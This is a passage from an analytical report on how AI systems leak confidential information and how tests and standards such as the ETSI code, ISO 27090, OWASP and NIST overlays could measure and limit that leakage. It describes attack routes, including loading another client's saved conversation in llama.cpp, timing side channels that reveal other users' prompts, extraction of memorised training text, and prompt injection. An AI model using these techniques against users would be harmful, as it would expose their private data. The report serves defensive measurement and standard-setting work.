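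Some of these leaks would harm no one. El Yagoubi and colleagues distinguish between an agent sharing more than its task requires, the greater risk this creates, and an outsider getting the information. They mainly measured the oversharing. It may have no consequences if both agents run on one secure server that keeps no messages, but if the second agent belongs to another supplier, the message has left the firm.

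### Leaks from models on the user's own computer

A firm worried about suppliers could run a model on its own machines to keep prompts in-house. Ibrahim, Ikram and Salama (2026), in *The Illusion of Local Privacy*, tested how much protection this gives. Their tool, LLAnalyzer, plants a canary (here, a random code) in each prompt, then searches for it in places where it should not be.

The researchers tested four models small enough for a personal computer: Nemotron-3-Nano, Qwen3.5, Gemma 4 and Phi-4-reasoning-plus. They used two popular applications for running such models, LM Studio and Ollama, and the underlying program llama.cpp, which loads a model and answers requests. They identified four boundaries within this software and tested each separately.

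| Boundary | What it should do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Integrity | Reject a malformed model file before it can do damage | No failure found |
| Lifetime | Remove prompts from working memory once they are no longer needed | Prompts from 11 of 12 users still recoverable |
| Persistence | Avoid keeping unintended copies on disk | LM Studio kept prompts in a log by default; no copies found for Ollama |
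| Isolation | Stop one client from learning another's information | One client loaded another's saved conversation in 200 of 200 trials |

At the integrity boundary, Ibrahim and colleagues tested the file reader with about 100 deliberately malformed files, then ran a 24-hour automated search that made more than 12 million attempts to break it. The reader never crashed or loaded a bad file. They note that this covers only the inputs they explored. The result still helps to interpret the leaks found later, since it gives no sign that a corrupted model file caused them.

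The lifetime failure arose from ordinary programming. Software copies a prompt several times while preparing it for the model, and releasing memory does not erase its contents. After each answer, 13 or 14 readable copies of the prompt remained. When twelve users took turns on one server, the researchers recovered 110 copies from 11 of them. A patch that wiped some of the memory reduced this to 78 copies and cut the volume of recovered text by 69%, but prompts from 11 users were still recoverable. Reporting only the 69% would have made the patch look more protective than it was. To exploit these copies, an attacker needs a program, such as a malicious browser extension, running on the same computer under the same user account.

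LM Studio's log still held readable prompts days after the sessions that produced them. After the researchers turned off the setting that logs sensitive data and restarted the application, they found no more copies in the files they searched. A standard could require this setting to be off by default, and a tester could check it in minutes.

The isolation failure was the most serious for a shared system. If the operator has enabled conversation saving, llama.cpp lets a client with a valid key load any saved conversation, including someone else's. The program checks that the client may use the server but not that the conversation belongs to that client. In all 200 trials, a second client was able to load the first client's conversation. When the second client then asked the model to continue it, the answer revealed the planted secret in 126 trials. Gemma and Qwen revealed it every time, while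 Phi-4 did so in only 1 trial out of 50. A test that examined only Phi-4's answers would therefore have found a 2% leakage rate, even though the boundary failed in every trial.

Response times leaked information more subtly. The server stores and reuses its processing of the opening text of earlier prompts, so it starts answering sooner when a new prompt begins the same way. With Nemotron, the wait was 20 milliseconds for an opening the server had already processed and 786 milliseconds for a new one. The two sets of times never overlapped for any of the models, even over an ordinary internet connection. Someone who guessed the opening words of a confidential document could therefore find out whether another client had submitted them, even if the saved-conversation flaw were fixed.

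Neither experiment estimates how often real firms leak information, because the agents worked on invented tasks and Ibrahim and colleagues attacked only servers they controlled. The experiments do show that a test result applies only to the boundary tested. For example, a result of "no leaks found" in LLAnalyzer's integrity tests gives no information about the log on the disk.

### What a clean test can show

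Suppose an operator tests the right boundary and finds nothing. Let p be the true chance of a leak on each query. If the trials are independent, the chance that all n of them come out clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives approximately

p = 3/n

since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. After n clean trials, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the leakage rate is no higher than about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

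If 300 trials produce no leaks, the upper bound on the leak rate is 1%. At 2,000 queries a day, a system that passed this test could still leak up to 20 times a day. It might also never leak, because the bound is the highest rate the test doesn't rule out, not an estimate of the actual rate.

Small tests often miss rare faults. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates that a model producing harmful output once in 1,000 prompts would pass all 313 prompts in a well-known test set 73% of the time. Reducing that chance to 5% would take about 3,000 prompts, and the same arithmetic applies to leaks.

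Even a very low rate adds up. The chance of at least one leak in k queries is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If the probability p of a leak on each query is 1 in 10,000, the chance of at least one leak over 10,000 queries is 63%. A firm handling 2,000 queries a day would reach 10,000 in five days. To show that the leak rate is no higher than 1 in 10,000, the firm would need about 30,000 trials without a leak.

So a standard should require a firm to report the number of trials, the upper bound, and what that bound means at the system's expected volume of use, not just that the system "passed". A court applying Hand's formula could then use the bound as a ceiling on P, the probability of harm, instead of guessing. The court would still have to consider how serious a leak would be, since leaking one settlement figure can do more harm than leaking a thousand office phone numbers.

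### Attackers, related trials and faulty judges

These formulas assume that future queries will resemble the ones tested, but attackers deliberately look for queries that don't. An attacker who finds one malicious file that works can use it every time, so LLAnalyzer's 12 million clean attempts don't establish the failure rate below 1 in 4 million that the rule of three would give. For attacks, a standard should instead require evidence of who tried to break in, for how long, by what methods, and whether they changed tactics after seeing the defences. This evidence doesn't produce a rate, but a court could still use it to judge whether the effort was reasonable.

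Trials may also be less independent than they look. Suppose a firm reports 300 clean trials but asked only 30 questions, ten times each. If the system always treats a given question the same way, the firm has effectively run 30 trials, and the upper bound is 10% instead of 1%. AgentLeak has a milder version of this problem. Its margin of error for messages, about 1.3 percentage points either way, is calculated as if all 4,979 runs were independent, even though they come from 1,000 tasks repeated on five models.

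Published results from AI developers can be hard to use for the same reason. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined selected reports and found that an OpenAI result came from repeated attempts at one task, while an Anthropic result counted tasks with up to 30 attempts at each. Neither number can go straight into the formula as n. A reported rate of 0% is even less useful without the number of trials.

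A firm that adds safeguards can't multiply their failure rates either. Suppose information leaks only if two filters both fail, and each filter has passed 300 tests without a failure, which puts an upper bound of 1% on its failure rate. Multiplying the bounds gives 1 in 10,000, but this is valid only if the filters fail independently, and they may well miss the same paraphrase. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) describes a bound that does not assume independence. For these two filters it gives about 0.5%, fifty times the multiplied figure.

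Automated judges make mistakes. AgentLeak's judge missed 7.4% of leaks in a test sample and wrongly flagged 4.8% of harmless passages. At that rate, it would flag about 14 of 300 harmless passages, so a system that never leaked would fail a test that allowed no leaks. People therefore need to review what the judge flags. Ogundoyin and Ikram reviewed 503 cases in which their judge had found that two agents' information could be combined to reveal a protected fact, and they rejected all of them.

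Missed leaks are harder to deal with, because a clean result gives reviewers nothing to check. If a judge catches a share s of real leaks, the upper bound after n clean trials rises from 3/n to about 3/(n × s). After 300 clean trials, the bound would be 1.1% with AgentLeak's judge and 5% with a judge that catches one leak in five. *Catching One in Five* (2026) reports that a judge used to check AI agents that handle transactions caught only about a fifth of the known error patterns. A firm therefore has to measure its judge on examples that people have labelled, and those examples have to be its own. When Ogundoyin and Ikram applied AgentLeak's cut-off score to their data, the judge caught 81% of the leaks in a labelled sample, compared with 94% at a lower cut-off.

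When the measured rate is above zero, *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a correction:

true rate = (measured rate − false-alarm rate) / (share of leaks caught − false-alarm rate)

If the judge error rates reported in AgentLeak applied to whole runs, correcting for them would raise the leak rate for messages from 68.8% to about 73% and lower the rate for final outputs from 27.2% to about 26%. El Yagoubi and colleagues call their rates lower bounds because the judge misses some leaks, but this ignores its false alarms, which push the rates up. The correction is only a rough guide because they measured the errors on short passages, and a run contains many passages. Still, judge error alone is unlikely to explain the large gap between messages and outputs.

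### Whether a disclosure was proper

A more basic objection is that the same disclosure can be right in one case and wrong in another. Helen Nissenbaum's 2004 theory of contextual integrity defines privacy as the appropriate flow of information for its context. *Privacy Conductor* (2026) lists five features of a flow: who the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what kind it is, and on what terms it passes. An assistant can properly send a patient's blood pressure to a doctor who needs it for treatment, but should not send it to a financial adviser.

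AgentLeak takes only part of this into account. Its rules list the facts a task requires, but Ogundoyin and Ikram object that it defines a leak without regard to who receives the fact. *Loose Lips* (2026) criticizes AgentLeak for measuring whether someone can extract data, not whether cooperating agents disclose it inadvertently. That is only partly fair, since half of AgentLeak's tasks had no attacker and leaked just as much as the rest.

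Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues (2025), in *CIMemories*, tested for this problem by inventing ten people, each with about 147 personal facts in an assistant's memory. They asked models to write messages to recipients such as doctors, employers and landlords. For each message, some facts were necessary and others were inappropriate to share. They measured how many facts a model ever revealed in the wrong setting and how many necessary facts it included. Without the second measure, an assistant that disclosed nothing would get a perfect score.

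None of the eight models did well on both measures. GPT-4o revealed the fewest facts inappropriately, 14.8%, but included only 43.9% of what it should have. Qwen-3 32B included more, 57.6%, but revealed 69.1% inappropriately. Telling models to be careful about privacy did not solve the problem, because they tended to share everything or nothing. Leaks also accumulated with use, as the cumulative formula predicts. For GPT-5, the share of facts revealed in the wrong setting rose from 0.1% after one task to 9.6% after 40. It reached 25.1% when the researchers ran each task five times, so a tester who ran each task once would have missed more than half of the leaked facts.

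People disagree about which disclosures are inappropriate, so Mireshghallah and colleagues had GPT-5 label each fact from three points of view, ranging from very protective of privacy to unconcerned, and kept only the labels on which all three agreed. This makes the violations they counted fairly clear-cut, but it leaves out the disputed cases. GPT-5 was also among the models they tested, which may have helped its score.

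A firm can avoid some of this difficulty by writing its own rules before the test. The law firm could specify that the $4 million figure may go to lawyers working for that client, but not to lawyers on other matters, outside search tools or the other side. A tester can then check each recipient without settling what privacy means. The test should include different kinds of recipients. *CI-Work* (2026), a test of workplace assistants, found that the assistants leaked more when writing to superiors than to subordinates, and generally less to outsiders than to colleagues, so a test with only outside recipients could make an assistant look safer than it is. A leakage test would not show whether the rules themselves are fair to the people whose information the firm holds.

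Software can apply such rules as well as test them. Ogundoyin and Ikram built a filter that checks who is about to receive a protected fact before deciding whether to remove it. It reduced unauthorised disclosure from 96.7% to 29.3%, almost as much as a filter that removed every protected fact it detected. It also let through 94.1% of the disclosures the rules allowed, compared with 20.5% for the blanket filter. Nearly all the remaining leaks were facts the software had failed to recognise, a problem that often makes leaks hard to count as well.

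## A proposal to standardise the measurement of memorisation

The experiments with agents and local models followed information that entered a system while it was running. A model can also leak text from its training data, and developers have no agreed test of how much a model has memorised. In *A Strategic Zero Draft*, Wei and Jia (2025), a doctoral student and adviser at the University of Southern California, asked the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to provide such a test and to set best practices for measuring and reducing memorisation. NIST is a US government agency that publishes technical guidance on measurement and computer security.

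Wei and Jia's reasons were largely legal. Disputes over training data often focus on a yes-or-no question, such as whether a firm may train on copyrighted books at all, even though some models memorise far more than others. A common measure would let judges and regulators take that difference into account. They added that such standards "would not replace the role of courts or other federal agencies", which is also how negligence law treats other voluntary standards.

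### What NIST has done so far

A zero draft is a text that NIST prepares before a standards body begins formal work. NIST announced its zero drafts pilot project in March 2025, after hearing that AI standards take too long to develop and draw on too narrow a range of expertise. As NIST describes the process, it first proposes topics and asks the public which matter most. For each topic it selects, it publishes a concept paper, collects comments, writes a draft and revises it. It then submits the result as a proposal to a standards body, whose members can change or reject it.

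NIST chose two topics for the pilot: documenting models and datasets, and testing AI systems. It kept terminology and synthetic content in reserve. Memorisation was on neither list when NIST updated its project page on 30 July 2026, so the agency has apparently not taken up the proposal, although it still invites suggestions.

The draft *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026) provides a form with no field for memorisation. The default version requires developers to describe any personal information they know a dataset contains, but not to test whether the model repeats it. The form also covers only the model's design and parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), so it leaves out output filters, retrieval and tools. However, anyone may write a "profile" that adds fields to the form or makes optional ones compulsory. An industry group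 could use a profile to require memorisation results without waiting for NIST.

NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025) outlines a general framework that will not prescribe particular methods, because the field is changing too fast. Wei and Jia, however, consider research on memorisation mature enough to standardise. Both could be right, since memorisation is an older and narrower subject than AI testing as a whole.

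NIST has done more on terminology. Its draft taxonomy of attacks on machine learning (NIST, 2023) listed memorisation under privacy attacks. A new edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin et al., 2026), is open for comment until 18 December. Shared terms would help a later standard, but a taxonomy does not set a test for memorisation.

### Three ways to measure memorisation

The simplest way to measure memorisation is to give a model the opening of a text from its training data and check whether it continues with the original wording. Researchers have used this method to show that larger models memorise more, and that models memorise a text better the more often it appears in the training data. But a capable model can also complete text that was not in its training data. If a contract contains the words "shall be governed by the laws of the State of", a model that adds "New York" may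 be guessing. Guessing becomes a less likely explanation as the passage gets longer and less predictable. A failed completion is also weak evidence that the model has not memorised the text, because a different prompt might have worked.

A developer can account for guessing by setting aside some documents at random before training. A tester then runs the same completion test on the documents the model saw and on those it did not. Suppose the model completes 6% of the first group and 2% of the second. Because the documents were split at random, the difference of four percentage points must come from training, apart from sampling error. The comparison gives an average and does not establish which passages the model memorised. It also works poorly for rare kinds of information. If the documents set aside contain few email addresses, the tester can conclude little about how well the model memorises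 them. The comparison will also understate memorisation if the training data contains copies of documents that were set aside, such as a press release under another heading.

In the third method, the developer plants canaries in the training data, whereas Dragos planted them in prompts. A made-up record with a long random number exists nowhere else, so a model that gives that number an unusually high probability almost certainly learned it in training. The developer can make canaries that look like email addresses or account numbers, and so measure memorisation of the kind of information it is worried about. Wei and Jia mention a stricter option, in which the developer plants the random sequence that is easiest to memorise and uses it to estimate an upper limit on what the model could have memorised. The main drawback is that someone has to plant the canaries before training, so a customer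 can't use this method on a finished model.

### Scoring a canary

Wei and Jia do not specify a score for canaries. A common one is exposure, which Nicholas Carlini and colleagues introduced in *The Secret Sharer* (2019). The tester lists every value the canary could have had and ranks the values by how probable the model considers each one. Then

exposure = log₂(number of candidates) − log₂(rank of the canary)

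Suppose the canary is a nine-digit number, the length of a US Social Security number. There are a billion candidates, and log₂ of a billion is about 29.9.

| Rank of the canary | Exposure in bits | Chance that a number the model never saw would rank as high |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.9 | 1 in 1 billion |
| 1,000 | 19.9 | 1 in 1 million |
| 1 million | 10.0 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 500 million | 1.0 | 1 in 2 |

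Each additional bit halves the chance of getting such a result by luck, so an exposure of 19.9 bits is very strong evidence of memorisation even though 999 other numbers ranked higher.

Exposure measures how much the model would help someone who is guessing. If the right answer ranks 1,000th among a billion candidates, an attacker who can rank them with the model needs at most 1,000 guesses, compared with about 500 million on average without it. A login page that locks after five wrong attempts would probably stop this attacker, but an encrypted file that the attacker can try to open at home would not. A court could not use exposure as P in Hand's formula, because exposure is not the probability of a leak. Even the top candidate out of a billion may be so improbable that the model would hardly ever write it. To estimate P, a tester would have to prompt the model many times and count the leaks.

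The score also works badly for secrets with few possible values. If the settlement figure in the law firm's memo could be a whole number of millions from one to nine, the highest possible exposure is 3.2 bits, and the right answer would rank first by luck one time in nine. The firm could instead plant 50 invented memos, each with a figure chosen at random. Luck alone would put five or six of the figures first. If 40 came first, the model would clearly have memorised them.

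### Results from models with planted text

Wei later helped to build *Hubble*, a set of reference models for this kind of research (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025). The team trained models in pairs on the same web text, but added material such as book passages, invented biographies and chat logs to the training data of one model in each pair. They chose at random which passages to add and how many copies of each, up to 256, so they could measure how repetition affected memorisation. The main models had 1 billion or 8 billion parameters and trained on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

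With the same number of copies of the planted text, the models trained on more text memorised less. The larger models memorised more. When the planted text appeared only in the first quarter of training, the finished model had forgotten it, but when it appeared only in the last quarter, the model memorised more than if the copies had been spread throughout. If a developer keeps early versions of a model, they may therefore still contain text that the final version has forgotten.

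These results are discouraging for a firm that fine-tunes a model on its own files, because those files are a small collection and come last in training. But Wei and colleagues tested only the initial training, and they caution that memorisation works differently in fine-tuning. Their results may also not carry over exactly to commercial models. Meta's Llama 3, for example, was trained on 15 trillion tokens, 30 times as many as the largest run in *Hubble*.

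How much a model appeared to have memorised depended heavily on the test. An attacker who already knew most of a biography could recover the missing details from the larger model trained on the smaller collection with nearly 100% accuracy after only 16 copies. An attacker who knew only the person's name did much worse. In the chat logs, the model did little better than chance when Wei and colleagues gave it a username and asked it to pick the matching description from ten. When they gave it the description and asked for the username, it was right up to 34% of the time, compared with 10% by guessing.

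The choice of score mattered too. A score based on the model's probabilities detected memorisation of Wikipedia passages with four copies, but a test of exact reproduction detected it only once there were 16. Wei and colleagues conclude that numerical measures alone are unlikely to be useful in copyright disputes. This somewhat weakens the argument that the subject is ready for a standard. NIST could still standardise how developers report their tests, including the prompts, the score and the attacker's assumed knowledge, before anyone agrees on a pass mark.

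### Reducing memorisation

Wei and Jia identify three points at which a developer can act. Before training, it can remove duplicate documents and search for similar ones. Stout's *LLMs Are Not Databases* (2026), a brief for the International Center for Law and Economics (ICLE), a US research centre, reports that removing duplicates can cut word-for-word memorisation tenfold. But when Wei and colleagues trained models on differently worded versions of each biography, attackers could still extract the personal details. An attacker who knew only a name did better against the larger model when it had trained on many versions than when it had trained on exact copies. If the $4 million figure appears in a memo, two emails and a meeting note, software that looks for identical documents will remove none of them.

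During training, developers can adjust settings such as the learning rate, which controls how much the model changes at each step. They can also use differential privacy, which adds noise so that no single record has much influence on the result. According to Stout, differential privacy usually makes the model less capable.

After training, developers can change how the model chooses its words to make exact copying less likely. They can also filter its output, although a filter that looks for exact copies would miss paraphrases. Researchers are also developing "unlearning", which tries to remove particular information from a trained model. Stout calls these techniques immature, since they can damage the model or leave the information in place. A standard should therefore require a new memorisation test after unlearning, with prompts that the developer did not use to tune the unlearning.

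### Whether memorisation is a serious risk

Stout argues that people wrongly picture a language model as a database of personal records. The model's parameters hold patterns for predicting text, and Stout considers memorisation of personal information atypical. It mostly affects people whose details appear repeatedly online, such as academics and public figures. On this view, the risk to privacy arises mainly when a system puts information in an answer or someone uses it, and US privacy law generally attaches liability at the same points. (Whether the model itself contains personal data is a separate question for privacy law.)

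The brief relies on several low rates. In recent tests by developers, models given a short extract from their training data continued it word for word in about 1% to 4% of cases. An earlier study by Carlini and colleagues confirmed 604 memorised passages in more than 600,000 outputs from GPT-2, or about 0.1%. Neither figure measures the chance that a given person's information will leak. Stout acknowledges that the developers' tests used ordinary text and do not measure whether someone could extract sensitive personal information. The GPT-2 figure is also a minimum, because Carlini and colleagues checked by hand only 1,800 outputs that they had selected as likely to contain memorised text. About a third of those did.

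*Extracting books from production language models* (2026) reports that researchers recovered entire books in a few cases from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a commercial model that Anthropic released in February 2025. This fits poorly with Stout's statement that narrative prose rarely reappears in the same form. But the researchers mostly chose books that another model was known to have memorised heavily, so their results do not give a rate for books in general. Well-known books also presumably appear many times in training data, whereas a private person's phone number usually does not. The experiment does not measure how often commercial models reveal personal data, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet is several generations behind the models of late 2026.

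Stout is probably right that a large general-purpose model is unlikely to reveal a private fact that appeared once in its training data. *Hubble*'s results support this, and Mireshghallah and Li take the same view. But the argument is much weaker for a model that a firm has fine-tuned on confidential files. Stout also gives too little weight to access to the model itself. Someone who steals a fine-tuned model can run it without the firm's output filters and rank as many candidate secrets as they like. The firm should therefore protect the model as carefully as the most confidential file used to train it.

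### How much of a leakage standard it should occupy

A leakage standard should cover memorisation only briefly, and most of the requirements in that part should apply only to firms that train models on confidential material. Nearly half the privacy papers that Mireshghallah and Li counted were about memorisation, but it is only one of the seven points where the law firm's memo could leak.

A firm that buys access to a general model and does not train it would have little to do. It should ask the developer for its memorisation results, which some developers, including Google, have already published. It should also make sure the provider does not train on its prompts.

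A firm that fine-tunes a model on client files should plant canaries among each client's documents and test for them before anyone uses the model. The testers should try several kinds of prompt, including some that supply facts an opponent would already know. They should report the number of copies planted, the exposure and how often the model wrote the canary. Even if the results are good, the firm should not let lawyers for one client use a model trained on another client's secrets. It could avoid most of this work by leaving client files out of training and having the assistant retrieve them when needed. Software can check whether a lawyer may open a file, but it cannot do the same for text that a model has memorised.

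## The British code, the European and ISO standards, and NIST's unfinished overlays

There is still no agreed test for memorisation, but governments and standards bodies have begun to write broader security requirements for AI. The most developed set started as a voluntary British code in January 2025 and became a European standard that December. Many of its provisions apply to the leaks described so far, though few mention leakage directly.

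### From a British code to a European standard

The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) has 13 principles, which cover an AI system from design to disposal. The government consulted on its plan in 2024, and 80% of respondents supported it. The government intended the code to become an international standard through ETSI, a European standards body for telecommunications and computing. ETSI published a version as a technical specification in April 2025. After a three-month approval procedure, the specification became ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), or EN 304 223. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting standards.

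ETSI kept nearly all of the code's wording but renumbered its provisions. Provision 2.6, for example, is 5.1.2-6 in the standard. The UK government (2025) promised to update the code to match ETSI's version.

Of the standard's 72 provisions, 49 contain a "shall", which marks a requirement, and 23 contain only a "should", which marks a recommendation. Both documents are voluntary, so the difference matters mainly when a firm claims to comply or promises a customer that it will. The firm must then meet every "shall" that applies to it, but the customer could hardly sue it for ignoring a "should". A court deciding a negligence case would not have to follow this distinction, and could still find the firm liable if skipping a recommended check was careless.

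The provisions assign duties by role. Developers create or adapt a model or system, System Operators run it in their organisation, and Data Custodians control the permissions on its data. End-users use it, and Affected Entities are outsiders who may never use it. One firm can have several roles. The law firm would be a System Operator because it runs the document assistant, and a Data Custodian because it decides who may open each file. If it fine-tuned a model on client files, it would also be a Developer and take on many more duties. The manufacturer whose settlement memo is in the document store comes closest to an Affected Entity. The code does little for it beyond recommending that Developers and System Operators help Affected Entities during and after a security incident.

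Provision 3.1.3 requires System Operators to apply controls to the risks they find, taking into account the cost and their own "corporate risk tolerance". This resembles Hand's formula, except that Hand counted the harm to everyone, including cargo owners. A firm with a high tolerance for risk could therefore follow the code and still leave its clients exposed to losses that a court would have expected it to prevent.

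### Which provisions a tester could check

Some provisions describe how a system should behave, so a tester can try it out. Others require a firm to assess, record or communicate something, and an auditor can check those only by reading documents. These are the provisions that bear most directly on leakage:

| Provision | What it covers | Wording | How to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 | Withstanding attacks, unexpected inputs and failures | Shall | Test, though there is no pass mark |
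| 2.6 | Giving the system only the permissions it needs on other systems | Shall | Test; documents for the risk assessment |
| 2.7 | Investigating outside providers | Shall | Documents |
| 3.1.1 | Reviewing threats when someone adds or changes a setting | Shall | Documents |
| 3.2 | Warning operators and users of threats the developer cannot resolve | Shall | Documents |
| 5.4 | Protecting sensitive data against unauthorised access | Shall | Test |
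| 6.1 | Evaluating access controls and choosing measures | Shall | Documents |
| 6.2 | Limiting attacks through a developer's programming interface | Shall | Test |
| 6.3 | Keeping non-public training data in training and development environments | Shall | Search other systems for canaries |
| 8.3 | Recording changes to hidden instructions | Should | Documents |
| 9.1, 9.2 | Testing before release and before deployment | Shall | Documents |
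| 9.4 | Checking whether outputs let users reconstruct training data or non-public parts of the model | Should | Test |
| 10.1 | Telling users how the system will use, access and store their data | Shall | Documents; a canary can expose a false statement |
| 11.1 | Providing security updates where possible | Shall | Documents; test whether the update works |
| 12.1 | Logging system and user actions | Shall | Test |
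| 12.2, 12.3 | Analysing logs and monitoring internal states | Should | Simulate a leak and see whether anyone notices |
| 13.1, 13.2 | Securely deleting data when transferring or retiring a system | Shall | Documents; a test can only disprove deletion |

Provisions 2.6 and 5.4 are the most useful for a document assistant. A tester can put a canary in one client's file, log in as a lawyer who works only for another client, and ask questions that should not retrieve it. If the canary appears in an answer or a log that this lawyer can read, the boundary has failed. The code does not specify how many questions to ask. Under 9.1 and 9.2, a firm that asked ten questions has done its testing just as much as one that asked 30,000, although after ten clean answers the leak rate could still be about one in four. (The rule of three is only approximate for such small samples.)

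Provision 9.4 is the closest to a leakage test, but it is only a recommendation. It concerns only the training data and the model itself, so a developer could follow it exactly without checking whether an assistant shows one client's retrieved memo to another. The recommendation to monitor internal states could cover messages between agents, where El Yagoubi and colleagues found most of the leaks, but it applies only where monitoring would help with security threats. A leakage standard would need to turn both recommendations into requirements and name the channels to test.

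Provision 12.1 requires logs, but the code has no specific rule about what they may contain or who may read them. Although the general duty to protect sensitive data presumably applies, an operator could still satisfy 12.1 by keeping a full copy of every prompt, including the memo.

Provision 3.1.1 applies well to boundary erosion. It seems fair to read connecting a new agent or tool as changing a setting. If so, the firm must consider the risks each time and will have a dated record that it did. The record would not prove that the firm's conclusion was sensible, but a court could use it as a starting point.

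The code would have helped the customers affected by EchoLeak and the Grok attack less. Developers must warn operators about threats the developers cannot resolve, and operators must pass the warning on. Microsoft was preparing a patch for EchoLeak, so it could have argued that it could resolve the threat and did not have to give a warning. Provision 11.1 requires security updates "where possible" but sets no deadline, so a developer could leave a flaw open for months without clearly breaching it.

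Outside suppliers are also hard to check. Under the British code, a firm must investigate a provider and "should" ensure that the provider follows the code. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) compared seven other groups of frameworks and regulations and found that none required providers to let customers verify which model had processed a request. The British code doesn't require this either. A reseller could send a firm's prompts to a different company instead of the provider the firm investigated, without telling the firm.

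More detailed tests may fill some of these gaps. ETSI refers readers to a companion document, TS 104 216, for guidance on assessing conformance. ETSI took a similar approach with its security standard for consumer devices such as smart cameras. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *ETSI's consumer IoT cybersecurity 'conformance assessments'*, that standard lets manufacturers choose their security measures, while a separate specification explains how to assess the product. The German cybersecurity agency considers the results comparable between devices. Comparable results for leakage would require a common list of channels and a common way of reporting the number of trials.

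### Guidance from ISO and a ranking from OWASP

ISO/IEC (2026), a joint committee of two international standards organisations, published ISO/IEC 27090 on 14 October 2026. The standard describes security threats to AI systems and how to detect and mitigate them. Unlike the British code, it is guidance with no list of requirements to meet, so a firm can use it to plan its defences but not to show compliance.

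According to IsecT's *ISO/IEC 27090* (2026), a commentary by an information-security consultancy, the standard covers at least a dozen kinds of attack, including data poisoning, model theft and prompt injection. It has about a page on each, explaining the attack, its possible consequences, and ways to detect and mitigate it. IsecT objects that the standard largely disregards accidents, design flaws and insiders. This is a serious omission for leakage, which can happen without an attacker. The code error that led Copilot to summarise confidential emails involved none, and the agents in the AgentLeak experiment leaked just as often without one.

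OWASP's Top 10 ranks risks in language-model applications. *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (Coker, 2026) reports that the third version, published on 4 August 2026, puts prompt injection first and sensitive information disclosure second. Excessive agency (giving a model more tools, permissions or independence than it needs) rose from sixth to third. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* lists the other seven, two of which also bear closely on leakage: hidden context exposure, ranked eighth, and weaknesses in vectors and embeddings, the numerical indexes that many assistants use to search documents, ranked ninth.

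This edition also took account of recorded incidents, and a sponsor quoted by the OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026) says it was the first to compare the community's ranking with a large body of incident data. On incidents alone, prompt injection would not have made the top ten. OWASP suggests this is because security teams work hard to stop it, so fewer successful attacks reach public databases. That may be right, but the figures would look the same if attackers seldom used prompt injection or if victims seldom noticed it. The case for ranking information disclosure second is stronger, because practitioners' opinions and the incident record largely agree.

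A ranking sets no requirements for a firm to comply with, but after August 2026 an operator would struggle to persuade a court that a leak through prompt injection was unforeseeable. OWASP, whose advice is more specific than the British code's, tells developers to assume that an attacker will eventually get the model to follow hostile instructions, and to limit what the model can do and where its output can go.

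### An overlay for information flow

NIST's SP 800-53 is a large catalogue of security and privacy controls that US federal agencies use and many firms adopt. It covers information systems in general, and a control overlay adapts it to one kind of system. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* explains that overlay writers can select controls, modify them, add guidance and fill in values that the catalogue leaves open. NIST does not require organisations to use its AI overlays.

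The project began in 2025 and is meant to cover five uses: assistants built on language models, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents, and the work of AI developers. On 20 October 2026, NIST renamed it *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* (2026), after an executive order told federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The five uses stayed the same.

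NIST has not published a draft of the overlay for language-model assistants. The only overlay text on the project page is an outline for predictive AI, which covers systems that forecast equipment failures or screen job applicants. In that outline, NIST (2026) planned to publish an overview and the full predictive overlay for comment by June 2026, then the generative overlay, and to finish the series in 2027. In October the project page listed none of these drafts.

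The control AC-4, information flow enforcement, would matter for an assistant. It requires a system to enforce the organisation's approved rules about where information may travel, both within the system and to other systems. Access control, by contrast, governs who may open a file. Even when a lawyer is allowed to open the settlement memo, the assistant is not allowed to copy the $4 million figure into a web search.

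NIST's outline does not include AC-4, although it says that its list is incomplete. It does include a sample entry for preventing exfiltration, the removal of data from a system, but that entry mainly protects the model and its training data. For a retrieval assistant, the documents matter more. An AC-4 entry in roughly the format NIST proposes might look like this:

| Part of the entry | Possible content for a retrieval assistant |
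|---|---|
| Assumption | The document store records which lawyers may open each file |
| Life-cycle phase | Deployment and maintenance |
| Rules to enforce | Text from a client's file may enter a prompt only for a lawyer working for that client, and may not go to outside tools without approval |
| Change to the control | "Flow" includes copying text into prompts, tool calls, messages between agents, memory and logs |
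| Guidance | Ordinary software enforces the rules outside the model, and summaries keep the restrictions of their sources |
| Related controls | Least privilege (AC-6), output filtering (SI-15) and event logging (AU-2) |

Suppose a lawyer for another client asks what manufacturers usually accept in patent disputes. The search finds the memo, but the software checks which clients the lawyer represents and discards the passage before it reaches the model. When the manufacturer's own lawyer asks, the software adds the passage to the prompt with a label. If the assistant then tries to search the web or send an email, the label makes the software hold the request until someone approves it.

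The check has to happen outside the model. Zhou and colleagues identify five boundaries in services that run language models. One lies inside the prompt, between the developer's instructions, the user's request and text from outside. They point out that nothing in current models enforces this boundary, because all three reach the model as one sequence of tokens. Telling the model not to mention the memo is therefore a much weaker precaution than leaving the memo out of the prompt.

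Labels can restrict access too much. A summary that draws on two clients' files would be available only to lawyers who work for both, and an assistant that combines many sources might soon produce text that hardly anyone is allowed to read. Labels also cannot cover facts that a model memorised in fine-tuning.

### How EU law gives a standard force

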